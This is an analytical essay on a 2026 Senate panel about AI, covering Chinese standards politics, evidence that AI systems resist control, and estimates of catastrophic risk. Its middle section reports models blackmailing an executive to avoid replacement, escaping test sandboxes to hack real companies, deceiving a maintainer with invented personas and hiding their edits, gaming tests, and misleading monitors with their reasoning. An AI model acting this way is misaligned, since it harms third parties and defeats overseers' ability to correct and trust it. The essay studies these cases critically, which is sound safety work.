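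Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), two fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, make the fullest argument for the second claim in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They start from a Chinese technical standard for training data, which requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice, this keeps out material that the Party finds politically inconvenient.

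If another country adopted a similar rule, Chinese models would already comply with it. An American company would have to build a separate version for that country, leave the market, or suppress answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Google faced a similar choice with its search engine. It entered China in 2006 with censored results and withdrew in 2010.

Wong and Fedasiuk describe three ways such rules could spread. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with two international standards bodies in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet. China also makes regional agreements and has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. The most important route is probably trade. Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that has bought Huawei equipment and takes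 advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules for convenience.

On the third claim, Xue's institute, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, did make use of the event. A week later, it wrote of a "joint warning" and "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars". But the event probably added little credibility. Two weeks after the panel, the American president discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing, which did far more for China's standing than a panel hosted by a senator in the minority.

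### Which standards?

The argument about standards is strong for rules on what a model may say but weaker for the risk Sanders wanted to discuss. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on a test of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, the agreement would not require anyone to remove material about Tiananmen from the training data.

But the word "safety" can cover both kinds of rule. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists threats to "ideological safety" among the risks of AI. A government think tank's safety benchmark has a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial sovereignty and historical issues. American officials who agreed to "safety standards" without defining them could unknowingly agree to some of these political rules too.

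Xue gave the critics a small example when Sanders asked the panel about protecting children. Xue said that China's internet rules keep information safe for children "and also to social safety". Wong and Fedasiuk say that Chinese guidelines constantly emphasise "social safety" (*shehui anquan*), and they argue that Beijing has so far understood AI safety mainly as the security of the regime. Xue may have meant something more innocent, such as preventing fraud or panic, but Sanders didn't ask what the phrase meant.

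Wong and Fedasiuk still want the United States to join international bodies and argue for its own rules there, even if China's participation has been mostly for show. They criticise the Trump administration for treating those bodies as an obstacle to innovation. If they are right, Bessent's own government was doing more than Sanders to let another country set the global standard.

A column in Jewish World Review agrees that Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of power. It argues that China will not simply accept American rules, so the realistic aim is guardrails that both countries can accept.

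### What Xue and Zeng asked for

Xue made three requests:

- People should stop describing AI as a race between the United States and China.
- The two countries should find "safe zones" where their interests overlap, and develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. In the Tsinghua institute's text the protocols are "for emergencies".
- They should help other countries to build up their own AI capacity, so that a few countries and companies do not have all the most powerful tools.

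Zeng's were broader:

- Nobody should build superintelligence until there is evidence that it can be kept safe enough.
- Nobody should let AI decide how to use nuclear weapons.
- Scientists should speak independently of anyone's interests, and their warnings should lead to concrete, technically feasible action.

Neither man told the United States to pass a particular law or endorsed Sanders' moratorium on data centres. They also did not mention American export controls on advanced chips, an obvious complaint for anyone lobbying on Beijing's behalf.

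According to Pekingnology, the Post's editorial said that the two men "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Neither man argued for this. Xue mentioned the UN's scientific panel and its planned July talks only as examples of efforts he found too fragmented. Zeng mentioned the UN only because he had once briefed the Security Council. Xue's complaint might imply that the UN should do more, but he proposed joint work between the United States and China. Sanders, not Xue or Zeng, spoke of a treaty.

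Harrigan's "seat at the table" is also misleading, because no bill was under discussion and nobody at this table could decide anything.

The critics could reasonably be suspicious of Xue's request about poorer countries, because it closely matches Chinese policy. Beijing published its own plan for building AI capacity abroad in 2024, and Wong and Fedasiuk see such programmes as part of how Chinese rules spread. But Xue was inviting the United States to take part, and a country that gets help from both the United States and China is less likely to depend on Chinese equipment and advice.

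### What nobody asked

In his opening speech, Sanders warned about Americans' privacy, saying that AI could read every email and text message and track every purchase. He did not ask his Chinese guests how their government uses AI to watch its citizens, and they did not bring it up.

They did not mention political censorship either. Xue cited the 2023 measures on generative AI as an example of how China keeps its rules up to date, but he did not mention their requirement that services uphold "core socialist values". A viewer who knew nothing about China would have concluded that its AI rules were mainly about privacy, children and fake news.

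Rosen (2026) makes the critics' best point in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, calling it baffling that Sanders, who says AI threatens democracy and privacy, would take lessons on ethics from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights. "Take lessons" is an exaggeration, since Sanders asked Xue to describe China's rules and did not propose copying them. But he could easily have asked one question about surveillance, which would have made the discussion more honest.

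### How independent is an adviser to the state?

Zeng told the audience that the world needs scientists who speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit". He offered the four panelists as an example.

How far this is true of him and Xue probably depends on the subject. A Chinese scholar who condemned the Party's surveillance at an event in the US Capitol could lose much more than a committee seat, so we can infer little about their views from their silence on it. Stoll, whose article is hostile to Zeng, reports that he has argued that AI drives mass surveillance and discrimination, but she does not say whether he applied this to China.

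The evidence of Zeng's independence is stronger on the danger of losing control of AI. He signed both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction risk, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The pause would have affected China little, because it applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and no Chinese company was close to building one. But the prohibition on superintelligence that he now supports would restrict Chinese companies too, and the Chinese rules that he and Xue described don't require it.

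It also matters which of their claims a listener has to take on trust. Zeng said nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Tegmark and Krueger, who do not advise Beijing, said the same, and anyone who disagrees can rebut the claim by naming a method. Claims about Chinese regulation are harder for an American audience to check, and nobody on the panel corrected Zeng when he misstated how many ministries had issued the rules on humanlike AI. Sanders could have added a China specialist with no official role there.

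Some of the critics have interests too. According to NonZero, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm back a political fund called Leading the Future. The fund supports a group whose director, Nathan Leamer, called the event an "anti innovation party" with guests from "CCP-controlled organizations". NonZero describes such attacks as a new McCarthyism, but concedes that Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired. Sanders has also pointed to a critic's interests. When a different Post editorial called one of his proposals his "worst idea yet", he replied that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, Common Dreams reported.

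Having a stake in an issue is a good reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't make them wrong. Sanders' supporters can't consistently dismiss Andreessen because of his investments and ask everyone to ignore Xue's committee. NonZero's account of industry money also doesn't explain Sobolik's objection or Wong and Fedasiuk's argument.

### The charge that Beijing was behind it

A few critics went much further. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* claims that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders.

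China does seem to be trying to influence the debate. According to Rosen, OpenAI reported in June that people in China had used its models to write social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. In September witnesses told a congressional panel that China was using bot networks, state media and groups inside the United States to turn the public against AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026).

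None of this shows that Beijing directed Sanders or had anything to do with his panel. OpenAI found that the operation exploited worries Americans already had, and saw "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Its finding that the campaign had little effect is fairly credible, because OpenAI needs data centres and would gain from discrediting people who oppose them.

### Sanders' reply

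Sanders answered his critics before the event. According to Semafor, he told reporters that "if President Trump can sit down with President Xi," leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down too. He added that competition between the two countries did not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe.

This is a good answer to anyone who opposes all contact, as Butler seems to, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about giving China a platform. When presidents meet, everybody knows each is bargaining for his own country. Sanders presented his guests as scientists giving their honest opinion, so the audience had more reason to trust them.

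Bessent did not oppose all contact. On 14 May, two weeks after the panel, he said in an interview from the Beijing summit that the two governments were discussing AI guardrails, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). He thought China was interested because the United States was ahead. His position is consistent if he objects to Americans discussing rules with China without that advantage behind them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, likewise told Axios that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength".

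Only officials can commit a country to a rule, but they need scientists to tell them what to test for. Three days before Bessent's interview, Sanders' office published his request that Trump and Xi let top scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. The protocol that came up in Beijing was meant to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models, which is a different problem from people losing control of them.

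## Whether AI systems resist control and how well they are understood

Governments can agree on limits for dangerous AI behaviour only if someone can describe it. Tegmark and Krueger told the panel about an AI that blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, and about an agent that kept deleting a researcher's emails after she told it to stop. Both accounts are broadly accurate, but each omits something important. Better evidence came after the panel, when models from four companies broke into real computer systems during tests.

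Strong evidence supports one part of Tegmark and Krueger's argument, that developers cannot reliably align an agent or notice when they have failed. The evidence is mixed on whether a misaligned agent will resist shutdown, and there is almost none on whether a superintelligent agent would succeed in resisting.

### The blackmail test

Tegmark's story comes from a 2025 study of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. The researchers gave a model the role of Alex, an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, they told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

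In a second version, the researchers gave Alex no goal, and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities and simply performed better. They ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models. These are some of the blackmail rates:

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
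| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

Tegmark was right that nobody told the AI to blackmail anyone. No model blackmailed anyone in a control version of the experiment with neither a threat nor a conflict. But he got some details wrong. Kyle was not the CEO, and the AI, Alex, did not have to break into the email system, because reading email was its job.

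He also left out that the researchers had removed the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the CEO in time. The researchers had also rewritten the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

The scenario was contrived, as critics object, and Anthropic concedes most of this. It says it forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that putting the affair right next to the shutdown plan may have made them more likely to use it. The 96% blackmail rate therefore does not show how often an agent in a real office would blackmail someone, and Anthropic knew of no real case. But the test shows that the safety training of the time did not rule out blackmail. When the researchers explicitly ordered the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle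 37% of the time.

The difference between the two columns matters for Omohundro's prediction, which Tegmark said the experiment had confirmed. An agent that cares only about its goal should resist a replacement that would work against that goal but welcome one that would pursue it better. GPT-4.1 fits this well, since its rate fell from 80% to zero, but Opus 4 does not. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, while others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The study supports the claim that agents may resist shutdown, but Tegmark's explanation is probably incomplete for some models.

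His phrase "any goal" also needs qualifying. In a related experiment, researchers gave Opus 4 the chance to leak company secrets to a rival that shared its goal, and guaranteed that nobody would shut it down. Opus 4 leaked the secrets 84% of the time when its goal concerned individual autonomy, but only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. All eight goals tested led to some leaks, as Omohundro would expect, but the leak rate varied greatly with the goal, which fits Thorstad's view.

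Newer Claude models do better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% in Anthropic's later tests, which suggests that developers can train away a failure once they know about it. But the blackmail scenario was famous by then, and a newer model might have recognised it.

### The deleted emails

The researcher in Krueger's example was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and the agent was OpenClaw. Krueger said Yue asked it to clean up her inbox. According to Yue's posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed.

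This had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent ran out of room for its record of the session. It replaced the record with a shorter version, a process called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. It then deleted hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the same cause, and a partly AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), classes the incident as a malfunction. That is probably the right word for how it began, because an agent that has lost an instruction is not defying it. OpenClaw also did nothing to prevent Yue from switching it off.

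It is less clear why her later messages had no effect. The software may not have passed them to the model until the model had finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and carried on, which would be more worrying. OpenClaw later apologised and admitted that it had broken her rule, but this does not show which happened, because a language model will readily apologise whatever went wrong.

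The case shows that telling an agent to stop can fail even when shutting it down still works, and that people trust agents too early. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and most people who use agents know far less about alignment than she does. The case is poor evidence of a misaligned goal and no evidence of shutdown resistance.

Similar cases seem to be fairly common. Researchers documented nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' direct orders between October 2025 and March 2026, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which relies on a Guardian report. Reported misbehaviour rose fivefold over that period, but more people were probably using agents by the end of it, so the rise does not show that agents became less obedient.

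### Models that broke into real systems

AI companies test their models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve secret information. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that models had attacked real computers during such tests.

OpenAI disclosed its case first. Horne (2026) reported in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic went through its own records and announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August. CNN reported that month that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported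 in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The OpenAI case is the best evidence that a model can get past the barriers around it. Anthropic's four cases involved no barrier, because a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet even though it had been told that it had no access.

In September, Anthropic published a long assessment of what the models had done:

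- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real. When the researchers replayed the incident, the model usually carried on.
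- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In these four cases, the models did not conceal what they had done or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless, meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased toward interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue.

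In July Anthropic had given a more favorable explanation, that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the correction makes the product look worse, which is a reason to take the correction seriously. METR has also agreed to investigate independently.

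### How Mythos 5 talked itself into it

Anthropic examined the Mythos 5 incident most closely. Its researchers took each piece of information the model had received from the computers it contacted and showed it separately to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies classified 79% of these pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, while it had a task to finish, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled them that way about 1% of the time.

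The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route.

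Reminders became less effective within a few turns. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to leave alone any system not named in the task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Mythos 5's behavior gives some support to both sides of the argument about shutdown. Thorstad expects an imperfectly aligned agent to stop when people warn it of serious harm, and Mythos 5 mostly did when the warning was clear and recent. Krueger fears an agent whose goal is almost right. Mythos 5 pursued the goal its testers set but ignored limits they had taken for granted, much like the agent that closes customer complaints without answering them.

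Mythos 5 also looked for cryptocurrency on the real internet and tried to use payment credentials, because it needed a phone number to open an account. Its goal had nothing to do with money. This fits Omohundro's prediction that agents would seek money and other resources for the same reason that they would avoid shutdown.

The four cases support the claim that developers cannot reliably align agents or detect when they have failed to do so, though none of the cases involved resistance to shutdown. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models did not reveal misalignment this severe.

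### Deception in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July, after deliberately giving models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found misbehaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. That is a high rate, but it comes from a single exercise with the usual safeguards switched off.

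In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm.

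Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing applies to the four cases it assessed in September, not to Mythos 5 in general. AISI describes the agent's deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to.

A mistake in the instructions explains some of this behavior, because in a number of runs it made the exercise appear impossible to the agent within the intended limits. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

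One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. This is only weak evidence for the claim that a superintelligence could resist shutdown. Agents that help one another are harder to stop one at a time, but these agents were helping one another with an exercise and did nothing to stop AISI from ending it.

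AISI researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so ignorance cannot excuse those attacks. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so it is probably not a quirk of how Anthropic trained one model.

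### Good behaviour in tests

There is also evidence that models are improving. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran the simulation on newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming tasks that tempted models to leave their test environment, the rates were 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

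Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage counts against the idea that any capable agent will turn on its overseers when it gets the chance.

These results would be more reassuring if models could not tell a test from real work. In one experiment in the blackmail study, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before doing anything else. It blackmailed Kyle 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test, and 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real.

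Opus 4 wrote that it was in a test about three times as often as it wrote that the situation was real, so its average blackmail rate across both groups of responses was about 19%. A tester who saw only that average would think the model about a third as dangerous as it was when it wrote that the situation was real. The comparison is imperfect because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

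The problem gets worse as models get better at recognising tests. A dangerous model that always recognised them could score zero, just as a safe model would. Google's result and Opus 4.5's perfect score on blackmail could each have come from either kind of model.

A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises a test, because harmful actions in a setting it knows is simulated don't show that it would do real harm. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 said that the real internet was simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

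XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. If training explains the improvement, developers are making progress on a problem that Krueger does not expect them to solve in the foreseeable future, but they may have made very little if the models are detecting tests.

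One experiment suggests that training explains at least part of this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, which is known as reward hacking. It then put this version and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The altered version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the others never did. All nine faced the same test, so the difference is hard to explain by how recognisable the test was. The result also suggests that companies can create this danger by accident, because they can easily reward a model for cheating without noticing.

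### What researchers understand

Sanders asked whether it was fair to say that even leading experts do not fully understand how AI works, and Krueger called this an understatement. He said he had recently attended a workshop, which Tegmark helped organise, for researchers who study how to tell whether an AI might turn against people. When he asked who thought they had solved the problem, nobody raised a hand, according to the transcript in Pekingnology. Tegmark, explaining why he left interpretability, said that people are much closer to building something they could lose control of than to "understanding any of it".

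The people in the room were well placed to judge their field's progress, and they had an obvious interest in saying it was succeeding. But Krueger asked whether they had *solved* the problem. Cancer researchers would also keep their hands down if asked whether they had cured cancer, though they understand a great deal about it. The show of hands supports the claim that nobody can guarantee detecting a misaligned goal, but not Tegmark's stronger suggestion that researchers understand almost nothing.

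Anthropic's September assessment shows what interpretability could do in 2026. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which affect what it writes next. Anthropic used two tools to read them:

- A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English that is meant to explain them.
- The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a particular word.

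With these tools, the researchers found weak signs that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed. This check is useful because the case depended on whether the model meant what it wrote. But the first tool sometimes produces made-up content, and the second can only score single words. The researchers treated agreement between the two as meaningful evidence but still found it hard to interpret with confidence.

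They trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience with those. But the written reasoning was what had misled Anthropic in July. It also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When the researchers ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the model's repeated claims that nothing was real as true. When they removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about half. Better interpretability would help most in cases like this, where a model's account of what it is doing is wrong.

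Most of what Anthropic learned came from changing one thing at a time and seeing what the model did, which can reveal a good deal about causes. While developing Mythos 5, the company trained one version with a few exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries. In one kind of exercise, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that it couldn't be done. Employees found a version trained without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

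Researchers later compared the released model with a version that had been given more exercises of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. The company could have released a better-aligned model with methods it already had.

Developers can therefore find out what improves a model's behaviour without knowing how the improvement works inside it. But someone has to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so it learned about the problem from the incidents. It still does not know the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

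Learning from incidents might come too late with a superintelligence, which is a good reason to want better tools before anyone builds one. But the 2026 incidents cannot show what such a system would do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that Zeng co-led, is similarly cautious. It says the most pressing concerns are crime, false information and failures of critical systems, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "remain insufficiently understood".

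## How likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come

The speakers gave numerical estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, though researchers still understand its causes poorly. These estimates are personal judgements, best read as a measure of how worried the speakers are. Krueger overstated what surveys of AI researchers have found. He also expected superintelligence much sooner than most forecasters did that spring, although by May one measure of AI progress had nearly reached the level those forecasters expected at the end of the year.

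### What the estimates cover

Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Tegmark and Krueger both answered that the risk was higher, but they had different outcomes in mind and made different assumptions:

| Whose estimate | Probability | Outcome | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, in public | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | None stated |
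| Hinton, before allowing for other experts' views | More than 50% | An existential catastrophe | None stated |
| Tegmark | "A lot higher than 20%" | The end of civilisation as we know it | AI stays completely unregulated |
| Krueger | More than 50% | Extinction or something equivalently bad | Nobody does anything about it |

Krueger described Hinton's view fairly. In a 2024 video, Hinton gave both figures and the same reason for lowering his own, which was deference to his colleagues. Deferring to them is sensible when nobody has good data, but it means Hinton's public figure partly reflects their estimates, so listing it alongside other experts' estimates counts some of those experts twice.

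Hinton gives only a rough estimate of the risk. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, he said 10% seemed a not unreasonable figure but that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He also said it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%. A month later he told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

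Estimates of the risk depend on assumptions about whether governments will act. Suppose Krueger puts the risk at 60% if nobody acts and 10% if governments act decisively, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. His overall estimate would then be 35%, which is not far from Hinton's public range. Krueger never gave a figure for the risk if governments act, so it is unclear how far his overall estimate is from Hinton's.

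### Tegmark's paper

Tegmark said he based his opinion on a paper he had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), estimated how often weaker AI could successfully supervise stronger AI in simplified games. At one capability gap, the success rates ranged from about 9% to 52%.

Those rates are not probabilities that civilisation survives, because failed supervision leads to catastrophe only if the stronger AI would do something terrible when unsupervised and nothing else stops it. The researchers also told the stronger AI to defeat its supervisor, so the games don't measure how often an AI would try to do so without being told.

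Suppose supervision fails 90% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence has a dangerous goal, and a 50% chance that such an AI could do irreversible damage, the risk is about 14% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5). If both of those chances are 90%, the risk is 73%. The games provide some evidence about only how often supervision fails. They are a good reason to doubt one popular plan for controlling superintelligence, but they can't support an estimate of "a lot higher than 20%".

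### What AI researchers think

Krueger said multiple surveys show that most AI experts who publish in the top venues see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such survey. The 2,778 researchers who took part in October 2023 had published in six leading venues and were roughly 15% of those invited.

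Everyone got a general question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Each person also got one of three more direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
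| How likely are they to do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause it? | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Only the last question produced a majority, and it was a slim one. That question drew higher estimates than the second, but it should have drawn lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction. The gap may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or the last question's wording may have made the danger easier to imagine. Krueger could fairly have said "nearly half".

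His reference to "multiple surveys" had weaker support. Grace and colleagues also discuss a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, about 20% of those invited, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That survey reached only about 5% of the people it was meant to represent.

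The researchers' other answers were mixed. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. The share who saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though the researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

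These answers were two and a half years old when Krueger spoke. The same team ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute was running a newer expert survey on the night of the panel. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers answers from 20 April to 11 May, but the published highlights deal with AI's progress and benefits and give no estimate of the chance of extinction. The 2023 survey therefore appears to be the newest large one with published answers on that question.

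The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the second question, the average answer was about 50%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably already worried about it.

Expertise in AI may not help much in judging the risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them, so the difference in knowledge does not show who is right.

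### Ten percent in ten years

Krueger told the audience that even a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years would be "crazy" and unlike anything people had faced before. He offered the 10% figure as one that a less worried person might accept, not as his own estimate.

To convert it into a yearly risk *r*, note that humanity would have to survive ten years in a row with a total probability of 90%:

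(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, a limit Engels and colleagues also cite. Krueger's hypothetical risk is about 105 times that limit. Even a 10% risk spread over a century, which is closer to what the surveyed researchers had in mind, comes to about 0.105% a year, or about ten times the limit.

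The comparison understates how much worse extinction would be than a meltdown. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time. A society that insists on such a low probability of that kind of accident can hardly accept a far higher probability of extinction.

But the nuclear limit applies to each reactor. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so if each just met the limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year, close to Krueger's 1.05%. This makes the comparison less dramatic, though human extinction would still be far worse than a damaged reactor.

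Engineers estimate a reactor's risk from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and from an analysis of which combinations of failures would damage the core. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The comparison can show that a 10% risk over ten years would be intolerable if it were true, but it isn't evidence for the 10% figure. It is also unrealistic to assume a constant yearly risk, because most of the danger would come after someone built a superintelligence.

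Bengio goes further than Krueger and says even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable, as Fortune reported. Most people would probably agree if they lost nothing by giving up superintelligence. But the choice is harder if superintelligence could cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, and it matters a good deal whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

### The case for a much lower number

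According to Grace and colleagues, 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a median chance of 0.38% in 2022 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3%. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, were closer to the experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

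Some of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Tegmark and Krueger's argument about losing control has five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of 59%. At 80% each the total is 33%, and at 50% each it is 3%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly 20. The gradual loss of influence that Krueger described is a separate route to disaster, so it would add to the overall risk.

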